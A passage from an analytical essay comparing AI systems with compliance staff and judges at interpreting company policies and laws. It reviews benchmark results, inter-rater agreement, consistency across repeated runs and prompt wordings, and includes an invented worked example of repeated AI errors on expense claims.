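Malik and colleagues also state that roughly 70% of the decisions are "compliant". This conflicts with the 86.5% score for always answering "compliant", which must equal the share of decisions that are compliant. The 70% is probably a slip, because the figures for the individual contracts imply 64 violations among the 475 decisions, or 13.5%, and they match the separate report of five violations in one contract.

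PolicyGuard, the researchers' system, uses a language model for a narrower job. Before any review starts, it turns each guideline into a precise rule, then into a logical formula, and finally into true-or-false questions about the contract. Under one guideline, for example, a contract should not treat spoken information as confidential unless it requires someone to confirm that information in writing. The model answers whether the contract's definition of confidential information covers spoken information and whether the contract requires written confirmation. An ordinary logic program then reports a violation if the first answer is yes and the second is no.

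PolicyGuard reached 93.4% accuracy and an F1 of 73.7 with GPT-4.1 answering the questions, but it missed nearly a quarter of the violations in one contract and a third in another.

Clearer wording accounts for almost half of the gain in accuracy. When GPT-4.1 received both the original guideline and the tightened version, without a logic program, its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.4%. Ethos reports a similar result from rewriting policies to be longer and more precise. Selecting the most relevant paragraphs of a contract for the model made no real difference. Legal reviewers also corrected some of PolicyGuard's rules and questions during development, and the directly prompted model had no such help.

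An AI system may therefore appear to read a policy poorly when the policy is vague, and well after someone has settled what it means. Settling what policies mean is a large part of compliance staff's work. If their ruling on conference passes becomes one of the compiled rules, the system will apply it reliably, but this doesn't show that the system could have judged whether the ruling was right.

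### Newer models and repeated runs

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so Malik and colleagues also tested newer Anthropic models in Claude Cowork, a general tool for working with documents, on 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts. Using the original guidelines, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.0% accuracy and an F1 of 65.4. PolicyGuard, running on the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 87.1% and 70.8. Malik and colleagues conclude that a system's design matters more than the strength of its model. This seems too confident, because the accuracy gap of about two points amounts to three or four of the 160 decisions. Claude Opus 4.6 also did much better than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 75.6% and 52.6 with the same tool and guidelines.

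The researchers also ran every decision ten times, with the model set to vary its output as little as possible. They measured reliability with pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same case are all correct. For a case with c correct answers in n runs, pass^k is the number of ways to choose k correct runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. They averaged this over all cases. Pass^1 is then ordinary accuracy, and pass^10 is the share of cases that the system got right all ten times.

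GPT-4.1 with the original guidelines got 76.1% of decisions right in a single run (pass^1) but only 69.1% right in all ten runs (pass^10). An employee who asked such a system the same question twice could get two different answers. PolicyGuard fell only from 93.4% to 92.1%, and 97.0% of its decisions were identical in all ten runs. Those identical decisions include the 92.1% that were right every time. The other 4.9% or so, about 23 decisions, were wrong every time, so running PolicyGuard again would not have exposed the mistakes.

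### Agreement with panels of lawyers

Two studies each compare AI systems with several legally trained people. Both use laws instead of company policies and ask for a score rather than a yes-or-no answer.

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI products, such as credit scoring systems. They told it to make about a third of the products comply with the relevant article of the European Union's AI Act and to build violations into the rest. Three people from a team of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers then rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply. The researchers scored ten language models against the median of the three ratings, which they treated as the right answer.

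Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest. Its rating was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts, and its weighted kappa was 0.863. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and the weighted version counts large differences more heavily. OpenAI's o3 mini did worst, with a weighted kappa of 0.624. It was also lenient, rating 54.2% of the excerpts above the median and only 1.7% below it.

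The legal experts agreed with one another only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.651. One excerpt about credit scoring received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. Gemini's higher figure of 0.863 doesn't show that it was more reliable than the experts, because it was compared with their median rating. A median discards the odd rating out, so it is easier to match than any one expert's rating. A fairer test would compare each expert, and the model, with the median of the remaining experts.

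*PASTA* (Yang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested a tool that checks descriptions of AI products against several laws. Three practicing lawyers rated 324 pairs, each matching a section of a product description with an article of the EU AI Act or California's consumer privacy law. They gave each pair one score from 0 to 5 for relevance and another for how badly the product violated the article. This took them 8.7 hours on average. The tool can check a whole product description against five laws in under two minutes for about $3.

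PASTA ranked the pairs in roughly the same order as the lawyers' median scores, with a correlation of 0.761 for relevance and 0.626 for violations. Its violation scores were within a point of the lawyers' in 94% of cases. Low-severity cases were common, though, so a tool that always answered zero would also come within a point on many of them. PASTA tended to underrate violations that the lawyers considered serious. Yang and colleagues also chose the sections that PASTA had scored highest for violations, so the sample may contain few violations that it misses entirely.

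Adding PASTA to the panel as a fourth rater slightly raised its overall agreement. Some versions of the statistic rise whenever another reasonable rater joins, so the increase is weak evidence that PASTA was as good as a lawyer. The two studies suggest that AI models from 2025 could often predict what a small group of lawyers would think of a short text, though less accurately when the violation was serious.

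### Following a rule while helping someone

An AI system can read a rule correctly and still fail to follow it. In *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) set up chatbots for eight invented organizations, including a carmaker, a hospital and a bank. Each chatbot's standing instructions listed what it was and wasn't allowed to do. For example, the carmaker's chatbot could discuss published safety ratings but could not mention other manufacturers. The researchers used AI models to write 5,920 test questions and another, GPT-5-mini, to grade the responses.

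The seven chatbots in the main results handled plainly permitted questions well, with average scores from 97.5% to 99.8%. On plainly forbidden questions, average scores ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 40% for Gemma 3, a smaller Google model. When the questions disguised what the user wanted, for instance as a hypothetical scenario, scores fell to between 3% and 20%.

Some of these failures may come from the grading. A response to a forbidden question counted as correct only if the chatbot declined to give a substantive answer and broke no policy. A carmaker's chatbot that answered a question about a rival by describing only its own cars would fail, though many companies would be happy with that reply. Still, the gap between permitted and forbidden questions is large enough to matter. Employees who ask about gifts usually want approval, and a system that leans toward helping them could approve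 too many gifts.

Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems*, found a related weakness in six openly available models, most of them small. The models had to decide whether each of 225 requests broke any of nine company rules and, if so, which one. The best accuracy was 55.11%. One of the models tied for second place scored 53.33% by labeling nearly every request as permitted, which slightly more than half of them were.

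In one study, GPT-4.1 flagged too many violations when assessing contracts for non-compliance, while the chatbots in COMPASS allowed too much when helping customers. An AI system's strictness seems to depend heavily on the task its operators give it, so a company cannot assume that a system that scores well on one kind of task will do well on another.

### A vendor's test of compliance work

EQS Group, which sells compliance software, has tested AI models on a wider range of compliance work. According to Radical Compliance's *Study Ranks AI Models on Compliance Tasks*, EQS and a German association of compliance professionals chose 120 tasks in ten categories. In the first round, in 2025, EQS tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1.

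Holmes (2025), who directs compliance and ethics strategy at EQS, reports in *Where in the Loop?* that the models routinely exceeded 90% on work with clear rules, such as classifying policies. The two strongest models scored above 85% overall. On data analysis, the best model scored 88% and the worst 28%. In a multi-step review of conflicts of interest, the models could categorize an employee's disclosure and send it to the right reviewer, but they did worse at working out what else to ask the employee.

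EQS Group (2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with four newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first with 87.6%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with 87.4%. EQS announced that AI had "crossed a practical threshold" and could now reliably handle multi-step compliance work. The best overall score had risen by less than three points since the first round, so if AI did cross a threshold, it must have done so on particular tasks.

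EQS has an interest in showing that AI is useful for compliance and that choosing the right product matters, though its collaboration with a professional association makes the choice of tasks more credible. The published scores compare models only with one another. Without compliance officers' scores on the same 120 tasks, nobody can tell whether 87.6% is better or worse than a person would score.

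### Answer keys written by the people under comparison

Even a direct comparison of AI systems and compliance staff would have a problem with how answers are scored. Most of these studies use the judgments of people much like those an AI system might outperform as the correct answers.

| Study | What it tests | Strongest models tested | Who decided the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aryal and colleagues | Noticing conflicts within a document | GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two of the researchers |
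| Malik and colleagues | Extracting facts, applying company rules | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 | The company's legal and business reviewers |
| Marino and colleagues | Applying a law to a short text | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The median of three legally trained people |
| Yang and colleagues | Judging relevance, applying a law | Claude Sonnet 4 (named for the cost tests) | The median of three lawyers |
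| Choi and colleagues | Following a rule in conversation | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | Another AI model |

If compliance staff write the answer key, an AI system loses a point whenever it correctly disagrees with them, as it would on Ramp's measure of agreement with reviewers.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every question has a yes or no answer, the staff are right with probability q, the system is right with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the system's score against the staff's key is

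a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

If the staff are right 90% of the time and the system 95%, the system scores 86% when graded against the staff's answers. It gets the same score if the two accuracy rates are swapped, so the score cannot be used to tell which of them is better. When the staff are right 90% of the time, a perfect system would score only 90%, while a system that gave the same answers as the staff, mistakes included, would score 100%.

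A panel reduces the problem, because taking the median of three lawyers' judgments removes one person's mistake. It doesn't remove mistakes that most lawyers share. Similarly, an AI grader may make the same mistakes as the models it grades.

According to AFP and Reuters, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, after all of these tests. The published scores may therefore understate what current systems can do. As systems approach the accuracy of the people who wrote the answer key, a larger share of their apparent errors will be mistakes in the key.

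### Tests that could show who reads better

A company could measure recall by inserting known contradictions into a copy of its policy corpus and asking both the AI system and compliance staff to find them. Aryal and colleagues could not measure recall because they had no complete list of real contradictions. Malik and colleagues already use planted violations, but only to check that each of PolicyGuard's rules works. Most excerpts in AIReg-Bench were written to contain a specified violation, so researchers could score the legal experts and the models against the writing instructions, after checking that the text contains each violation.

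Planted errors are useful only if they resemble real ones. Marino and colleagues found that simple prompts produced violations that were far too obvious, and they spent considerable effort making them subtler. The method is also better suited to testing finding and noticing than interpretation. A company can plant an FAQ that conflicts with the gift cap, but this does not determine which document should prevail.

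To test interpretation, outside experts could judge the AI system's and the staff's readings without knowing which is which. Someone would first have to rewrite both in the same style, since AI prose is often easy to recognize. The experts would need to review only the cases where the two disagree. PolicyGuard disagreed with the company's reviewers on 6.6% of decisions, or about 31 of the 475, which a specialist could go through in a few days. Disagreements deserve this attention because the AI system may be right. Hundreds of STARA's genuine discoveries would have counted as errors if its evaluators had treated the human surveys as complete.

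Outside experts see the same documents as the AI system, but they lack the staff's knowledge of facts that affect a policy's meaning and don't appear in the policy corpus. For example, an expert who doesn't know that a supplier once used conference passes to win a contract may prefer the system's reading only because they lack that fact. The staff should therefore be able to submit such facts as evidence, as long as they don't reveal whose reading the facts support.

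Later events can also settle some disagreements. The company could record both readings when a question first comes up and see whether an auditor, a regulator or the board later endorses one of them. This takes years, and only a small and unusual share of rulings is ever reviewed. If the staff forbid the pass, the employee stays at home and nothing happens that could prove them wrong. If they approve it, a supplier who gains influence over a buyer is unlikely to report it. To get useful evidence, the company would have to pick some closed cases at random and have the board decide them again without knowing what the staff or the AI system had said.

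## Consistency: scattered human errors and repeated machine errors

A compliance team and an AI system could each misjudge one expense claim in twenty and still do very different damage. The team's mistakes might depend on who handled the claim and how rushed that person was, while the system might wrongly reject every claim of one kind.

*Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, divides error into noise and bias. Noise is unwanted scatter among judgments of the same case, and bias is error that runs in the same direction. People usually credit AI systems with less noise, and the evidence mostly supports this. Whether the systems also have less bias is much harder to establish.

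### How bias and noise add up

Say that a travel policy, correctly read, allows $100 for a certain claim. Four reviewers look at the claim separately and allow $90, $110, $120 and $120. Their average is $110, so their bias is $10. Their noise is the standard deviation of the four amounts, about $12. A common measure of total error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances from the right answer:

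mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here the bias contributes 100 and the noise 150, for a total of 250. The formula works because each reviewer's error is the group's average error plus her own deviation from that average. Squaring that sum produces the two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero across the reviewers because their deviations add up to zero.

By this measure, noise does as much harm as an equal amount of bias, and reducing either one helps even if the other stays the same. The measure does not account for who bears the errors.

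A company can measure noise without knowing the right answer by giving the same claim to several people. To measure bias, it needs to know the correct reading of the policy, which may be what people disagree about. So a vendor can easily show that its system is consistent, and a customer may mistake this for evidence that the system is right.

### Disagreement among professionals

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the term "noise audit" for giving the same cases to several professionals. In one audit they describe, an insurance company had its underwriters set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

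Judges also differ widely in the sentences they would give in the same case, according to studies described in *Women in AI Safety Hackathon Submission*, an unreviewed paper. The federal government responded in 1984 with mandatory sentencing guidelines, which the Supreme Court made advisory in 2005. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, cite a similar result from academic reviewing. In 2014 the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two independent committees, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted.

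Nobody appears to have published a noise audit of compliance officers, auditors or privacy lawyers reading the same company policy. The nearest evidence is AIReg-Bench, whose legally trained raters agreed only moderately. Compliance staff may agree more because they share an office, a history and a file of past rulings. They may also agree less, since policy terms like "reasonable hospitality" are vaguer than most of the EU's AI Act.

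Noise affects how much an AI system should believe a ruling. If one officer classed the conference pass as a gift and four colleagues would have done the same, the ruling reflects the experience of all five. If two of the four would have called it training, the ruling partly depends on who happened to answer the email. The company could check by asking all five separately.

### Language models beside federal judges

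Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have twice compared language models with American federal judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), they ran OpenAI's GPT-4o through an experiment that 31 judges had already completed. Participants decided a simulated appeal. The materials came from a real war crimes case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). Versions of the appeal differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

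Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked. They describe it as a formalist, meaning that it applies a rule as written even where the rule's purpose or fairness would favor a different result.

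Their second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Lawtee explains in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that the case involved a passenger injured in a traffic accident after accepting a lift from a friend. The judges had to decide which state's law governed the claim. Versions of the case differed in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a fixed rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, against a reported 52% for the judges. The judges did somewhat better with the fixed rule, but the difference was not statistically significant.

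GPT-5's perfect score is less impressive because every question was a variation on one accident, so it shows only that the model could apply one piece of legal doctrine without error. The scoring is also more reliable for the fixed rule than for the flexible standard, because applying the standard means weighing several considerations, and whoever wrote the answer key had to weigh them first. Still, 52% is a poor result for professionals who decide such questions for a living, and the gap is too large for the answer key alone to explain.

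*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports a much broader comparison of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges. Its six experiments covered about 50,000 decisions, and each used short invented cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a just result.

The models' decisions varied far less than people's but were much more rigid. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and models told to do justice disregarded the law, while people balanced the two. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Prompting them to consider sympathy for the parties helped somewhat, as did asking them to predict what a judge would decide instead of deciding themselves.

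The finding about precedents seems to conflict with *Judge AI*, where precedent had a strong effect on GPT-4o. Perhaps precedent influences a model when it is the main source of law in the case, but adds little when the model has a clear rule to apply. If so, a file of past exceptions might not make an AI system much more lenient about a firm $100 cap.

Katz's research page, *AI and the Law*, describes related experiments on contracts. People sometimes gave up a contractual right or shared a loss when the other side faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct.

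These results make the chatbot Ethos's mistake about the Hawaii trip look less like an accident, since Ethos also applied a rule as written and missed its purpose. The models in these studies are a year or more old, and newer ones may balance rules and purposes better. But a company that tells a system to "apply the policy" should expect it to do roughly that, with little attention to the policy's purpose.

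### Whether departing from the rule is a strength

The 52% may measure human error, or it may reflect judges' ability to depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad result. Posner and Saran suggest the second reading in *Judge AI*, in a passage that Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge, quotes with some amusement: "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". They add that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, and conclude that it must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

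The argument from students is weak because students could be worse than judges at running a trial, assessing a witness or settling a dispute, and still be better at following precedent on paper. GPT-4o's resemblance to students shows only that both approached this one exercise in the same way.

The argument that judges depart from the rule wisely is better, but it needs the departures to follow a pattern. If judges depart from the rule because it produces a bad result, they should mostly do so in the same cases. The judges in the war crimes experiment did follow a pattern, favoring the sympathetic defendant. Whether that was wise depends on what made him sympathetic and whether it had anything to do with his guilt. The inconsistency in the accident case is hard to defend as a sense of justice. The judges' decisions varied, and some contained plain mistakes of fact or law, according to *How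 Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by Posner.

Compliance staff can also depart from a rule openly. If the gift cap would stop an employee from accepting a $120 retirement present from a supplier she has worked with for thirty years, an officer can grant an exception and record her reason. Others can then check the reason and apply it to the next retirement, which keeps the benefit of human judgment with much less unwanted variation between decisions.

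Katz and Zamir's results suggest that models follow either the law or justice depending on their instructions. A company could therefore simply ask an AI system each question twice, once for the result under the written policy and once for the fairest result. When the answers differ, a person should review the case. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the system could easily flag too many cases, but it would at least reveal conflicts that don't show up under a single instruction.

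### Agreement where the rule gives no answer

A group of readers can agree closely and all be wrong, or agree on something that has no right answer yet. For example, in a study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues, three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from the Thai bar examination, using the same question, official answer and grading regulation.

Under the regulation, an essay with a correct conclusion earns 7 or 8 points out of 10 if its reasoning is good, but at most 1 if its reasoning is unusable. Three of the essays reached the correct conclusion about when a company's directors can bind it, but never cited the section that decided the question, an exception for outsiders who act in good faith. The regulation does not specify whether this omission makes the reasoning unusable. One examiner evidently thought it did and gave the essays 1, 1 and 2.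 The other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8.

The models divided differently. On these three essays, 22 of the 26 gave average scores in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell between the lenient and strict examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, came near the strict examiner, with an average of 2.33, and it did not stay in his range consistently. The pattern held across large and small models from many companies.

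As a result, the models look more reliable. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement, the three models that the researchers studied most closely scored 0.77 and the examiners scored 0.36. Without the three disputed essays, the models scored 0.79 and the examiners 0.73, so nearly all of the models' advantage in consistency came from a question that the regulation left open. These numbers are rough because there were only 15 essays, and the margin of error for the examiners' 0.36 runs from below zero to 0.71.

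The researchers describe the models as converging on the majority reading, which slightly oversimplifies the results. On one disputed essay, the lenient examiners gave 7 and 8, while the three main models gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. The models classed the reasoning as acceptable, a middle category that no examiner chose for that essay.

If the Bar Council now ruled that the strict examiner was right, all 26 models would have been too generous, with no sign of the error in their scores. Consulting another ten models would probably have made the grader more confident but no more accurate. The human examiners at least disagreed, so the Council can see that its regulation has a gap.

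The same caution applies to the conference pass. If 22 of 26 models classed it as training, their agreement would be much weaker evidence than agreement among 22 people who had reached that conclusion separately, because the models may have been led to it by something their training had in common.

Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, found another case of models agreeing mainly with one another. They had GPT-5.4 write legal assessments of recent free speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students and three other models then rated how thoroughly each assessment covered the steps in the Court's reasoning. On this measure, the models agreed with one another more than the students did (alpha of 0.41 versus 0.09). But each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average, at between 0.16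 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The students' alpha of 0.09 makes them look more erratic than they were. They came within a point of one another 87% of the time on a five-point scale. Raina and colleagues point out that most of the students' ratings were 4 or 5, and that agreement raises alpha very little when nearly every rating is high. The narrow range also tends to lower the correlations between models and students, so the study is weaker evidence of a real divergence than it appears from its figures.

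It also contains a more direct example of bias. The Court had found a violation of free speech in 77% of the cases, so always answering "violation" would have been 77% accurate. GPT-5.4 leaned towards that answer, and its accuracy was 77% with two of the three prompts and 82% with the other. A model with that tendency could have respectable average accuracy while repeatedly misjudging the cases in which a government had good reason to restrict speech.

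### Removing disagreement by rewriting the rule

Much of the scatter among readers comes from the rules themselves, so a company can reduce it by writing better ones. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested two ways of doing this. They studied the written principles that AI companies use to train models, which pose the same difficulty as company policies. They used 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and a panel of models that judged whether each response complied with a rule.

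They measured disagreement with entropy, which is zero when all panel members give the same verdict and highest when they split evenly. One method is to rewrite an ambiguous rule repeatedly until the panel disagrees less, much as an agency issues regulations to clarify a statute. The other is to keep the rule as written and tell the panel how to interpret it, much as judges follow accepted principles for reading statutes. Both methods made the verdicts significantly more consistent.

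Neither method shows whether the panel now agrees on what the author meant. Suppose a company replaces "reasonable hospitality" with "meals worth up to $75". Every reader will reject the $180 conference pass, and they will all be wrong if the board wanted employees to attend such conferences. Rewriting the rule this way is a policy decision, so someone with the authority to make it should approve the new wording. He et al. also note that drafters sometimes leave a rule open on purpose, either to win agreement or to let it adapt to circumstances they cannot foresee.

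An AI system can make the same kind of decision without anyone rewriting the rule. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate meanings, bypassing the discussion through which people would normally choose. The paper cites an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and asked ChatGPT to screen the catalog instead of reviewing every book by hand.

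Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that people and institutions also settle on one meaning all the time, but they give three reasons for treating models differently. First, a model is cheap and always available, so any tendency it has will affect a very large number of questions. Second, people are more likely to accept its polished answer as final. Third, an institution usually chooses a meaning through a known procedure, with an identifiable author whose decision others can challenge.

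The last reason gives compliance staff an advantage, but only in a company that runs such a procedure. Suppose employees in forty offices ask a chatbot what counts as reasonable hospitality, and it tells all of them $150. The company then has a spending limit that nobody chose. If a compliance officer had set the limit, employees would know whom to argue with. But an officer who writes "this is a gift" without giving a reason, and doesn't answer follow-up emails, is hardly better than the chatbot.

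### Different words, different answers

Researchers find low noise in AI systems partly because their experiments usually give a model the same wording each time, whereas employees phrase their questions however they like.

In 2024 a federal appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, considered whether an insurance policy that covered "landscaping" applied to installing an in-ground trampoline. He asked several chatbots what the word ordinarily means and found their answers helpful. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested how far one can trust such answers. They gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios and worded the question in nine ways. For example, they asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no", reversed the options to "no or yes", or asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that he was covered.

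Small changes of this kind could reverse a model's conclusion. The researchers also compared the models' answers with those of 1,338 American readers and found a moderate correlation at best. This comparison would matter for company policy too, since ordinary employees have to understand and follow it. Fourteen of the models were openly available and the other was GPT-4, so current systems may be steadier. But Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes larger experiments, with over 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which also found that models do not interpret texts as people do.

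Repeating a question word for word can also change the answer. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models chose the better of two responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. On average, 13.6% of a model's verdicts differed from its own most common verdict. The figure reached 56% on the worst task, and could exceed 50% because a model could also call a tie. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the result of all 50 runs 95% of the time. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of responses that were about equally good, so these figures reflect close calls more than everyday questions. The same model can be very steady on narrow questions, as PolicyGuard's repeat runs showed.

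In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman object that an ordinary chat window hides how much an AI's answers vary by showing only one. They recommend showing several answers side by side. They also worry that judges will turn to AI mostly for hard cases, where it is more likely to fail.

The same pattern could easily arise in a company. An employee who wants the conference pass can ask whether she may accept a $180 gift from a supplier, then ask whether she may attend a training event that a supplier has offered to host. If the second answer is yes, she will probably use that one. Purushothama and colleagues warn that people with a stake in the result could exploit models in this way. A company can make this harder by having employees enter the facts in a fixed form. It can also ask the system each question in several wordings and send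 the case to a person when the answers differ. Comparing the answers would catch errors caused by the wording, but not a misreading that occurs with every wording.

### An invented example: 10,000 expense claims

In this invented example, a company's policy pays for a taxi home after "late work", by which its authors meant any work ending after 9 p.m. The company decides 10,000 expense claims a year. Human reviewers get 1,200 of them wrong, approving some they should reject and rejecting some they should approve. Their mistakes are spread evenly across employees and policy clauses.

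An AI system would get only 600 wrong, all for the same reason. It reads "late work" as work past the end of one's normal shift, so it rejects taxi claims from the 200 employees who normally finish at 2 a.m.

| | Human reviewers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the night staff's 800 claims | 96 (12%) | 600 (75%) |
| Errors on everyone else's 9,200 claims | 1,104 (12%) | 0 |
| All errors | 1,200 (12%) | 600 (6%) |

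The system's mean squared error is half that of human reviewers, if an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0. When the company ought to pay a claim, human reviewers approve it 88% of the time, so their bias is −0.12 and their squared bias is 0.0144. Their squared noise is 0.88 × 0.12, or 0.1056, for a total error of 0.12. The system has no noise, so all its error is bias. Its squared error is 1 on each of the 600 taxi claims and 0 on everything else, for an average of 0.06.

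The company can easily detect human errors by sending each claim to two reviewers. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 21% of claims (2 × 0.12 × 0.88). Running the system twice doesn't reveal its errors, because it gives the same wrong answer both times.

An audit could expose the system's errors quickly. A random sample of 100 decisions would contain about six of them, all on the same clause, and only about one such sample in 500 would contain none. But the auditor has to know what "late work" means. If she reads it as the system does, or checks the sample with another model that does, she will find nothing wrong. The company could more simply compare rejection rates across groups of employees, which would reveal the problem with the night staff's claims without anyone having to interpret the clause. The night staff are also likely to complain, since they all have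 the same grievance. Many of the human errors will never produce a complaint, because nobody protests when the company pays a claim it should have refused.

Once someone finds the system's error, it is easier to fix than scattered human errors. The company defines "late work" as work ending after 9 p.m., reruns the night staff's claims and pays the 600 it owes.

The human errors have no single cause. Better training would reduce them, and so would more reviewers. If two reviewers check each claim and a third decides when they disagree, the error rate drops to about 4%, or roughly 400 claims, which is lower than the uncorrected system's rate, for a little over twice the work. Adding reviewers works only to the extent that their mistakes are independent, and the Thai examiners show that people can also disagree because they hold different but settled readings of a rule.

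The system's errors are harder to justify to the people they affect. Each night worker loses three taxi fares a year on average, whereas under human review she would have suffered about one error of any kind every two years. The company can truthfully tell her that the system makes half as many mistakes as people did, but she would have been much better off with human review. If she asks the system to look again, she gets the same answer. The company would also have trouble explaining why the staff who finish latest cannot get a taxi home, and it may face a legal problem if the night staff come mostly from one ethnic group.

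Random errors are unfair too, since two colleagues with identical claims can get different results from different reviewers. But the company can offer the unlucky colleague a second review, which has an 88% chance of being right, and no group of employees bears more than its share of the mistakes.

Given these figures, the company should use the system if it also compares results across groups, lets employees appeal to a person and corrects clauses promptly. If it only tracks overall accuracy, the 1,200 scattered human errors could well do less harm than the system's repeated ones.

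Compliance staff can also cause repeated errors. If they had ruled that "late work" means work past the end of one's normal shift, and every reviewer had followed the ruling, the night staff would have lost the same 600 fares without any AI system. A ruling reduces noise by giving everyone the same reading, so if that reading is wrong, everyone repeats the mistake. Human reviewers might apply such a ruling unevenly, or complain about it until somebody reconsiders. An AI system that defers in action will apply it to every claim, so the company needs a way for the system to report that it reads the clause differently.

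## What compliance staff know that the documents do not say, and how each side behaves under pressure

When an AI system and compliance staff disagree about a clause, the system may be missing a fact. Compliance staff sit in meetings, handle complaints and remember what went wrong last time, so they learn things that affect a policy's meaning but appear nowhere in the company's policy documents.

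### Facts that change what a policy means

Compliance staff sometimes know the unwritten reason for a clause. If an officer remembers that the company set its $100 gift cap to match its largest customer's limit, she has a reason to treat as a gift anything that customer treats as one.

Compliance staff also learn things from outside the company. A regulator may have remarked in a meeting that it regards free conference places as entertainment. The remark doesn't change the wording of the gift policy, but the policy exists partly to keep the company out of trouble with that regulator, so it is a reason to prefer the stricter reading.

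Tolerated exceptions are harder to interpret. If buyers have accepted passes for years and compliance staff have never objected, the company may have settled on reading its rule that way, or nobody may have been checking. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) describes how knowledge can emerge when experts repeatedly resolve the same mismatch in the same way, and proposes keeping process knowledge as shared, traceable memory for AI agents. Such a memory would show the system what people usually do, but somebody with authority would still have to decide whether the habit interprets the rule or breaches it.

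A past incident can settle the matter. Suppose that three years ago a supplier gave passes to four of the company's buyers, a month before they chose between it and a competitor. The competitor complained, and the board, which approves the code of conduct, agreed that passes paid for by suppliers would count towards the $100 cap from then on. The minutes record only a discussion of supplier relations, and nobody updated the old FAQ.

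Given this fact, the $180 pass is a gift and the ruling is right. The AI system may still have the best reading of the four documents. More skill in reading them would not help, because a better reader would probably reach the same wrong answer with more confidence.

Unwritten facts can also count against a ruling. If the board had instead decided that buyers should attend more industry events at suppliers' expense, the ruling would be wrong for a reason the system could not have found either.

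### Evidence outside the policy corpus

Some of these facts leave traces in emails, call recordings or expense records, where an AI system with access might find them without help. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a fictional financial technology company, with simulated versions of the software such a company uses. The answers to its questions depended on facts that other data implied but no question or document stated.

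One question was about the discount the company owed a customer for poor service. The contract record showed zero, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for each month in which the customer had to open an urgent support ticket, up to 15, and had admitted that the promise was not in the paperwork. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four months, so the correct discount was 15%. An agent had to distrust the contract record, find the promise among 3,506 recorded calls and apply it to the tickets.

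Each agent attempted eight such questions three times, and the best got 18 of its 24 attempts right. Four of the six language models tested got at most 6 right, whichever software connected them to the company's systems. At least two of those four had correctly answered more than 80% of ordinary questions, in which the question or a document supplied every rule they needed. The models included Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so the weakness is not confined to old systems. Gruenbaum and colleagues work for the company that built the benchmark, and eight questions about one fictional company are a small test.

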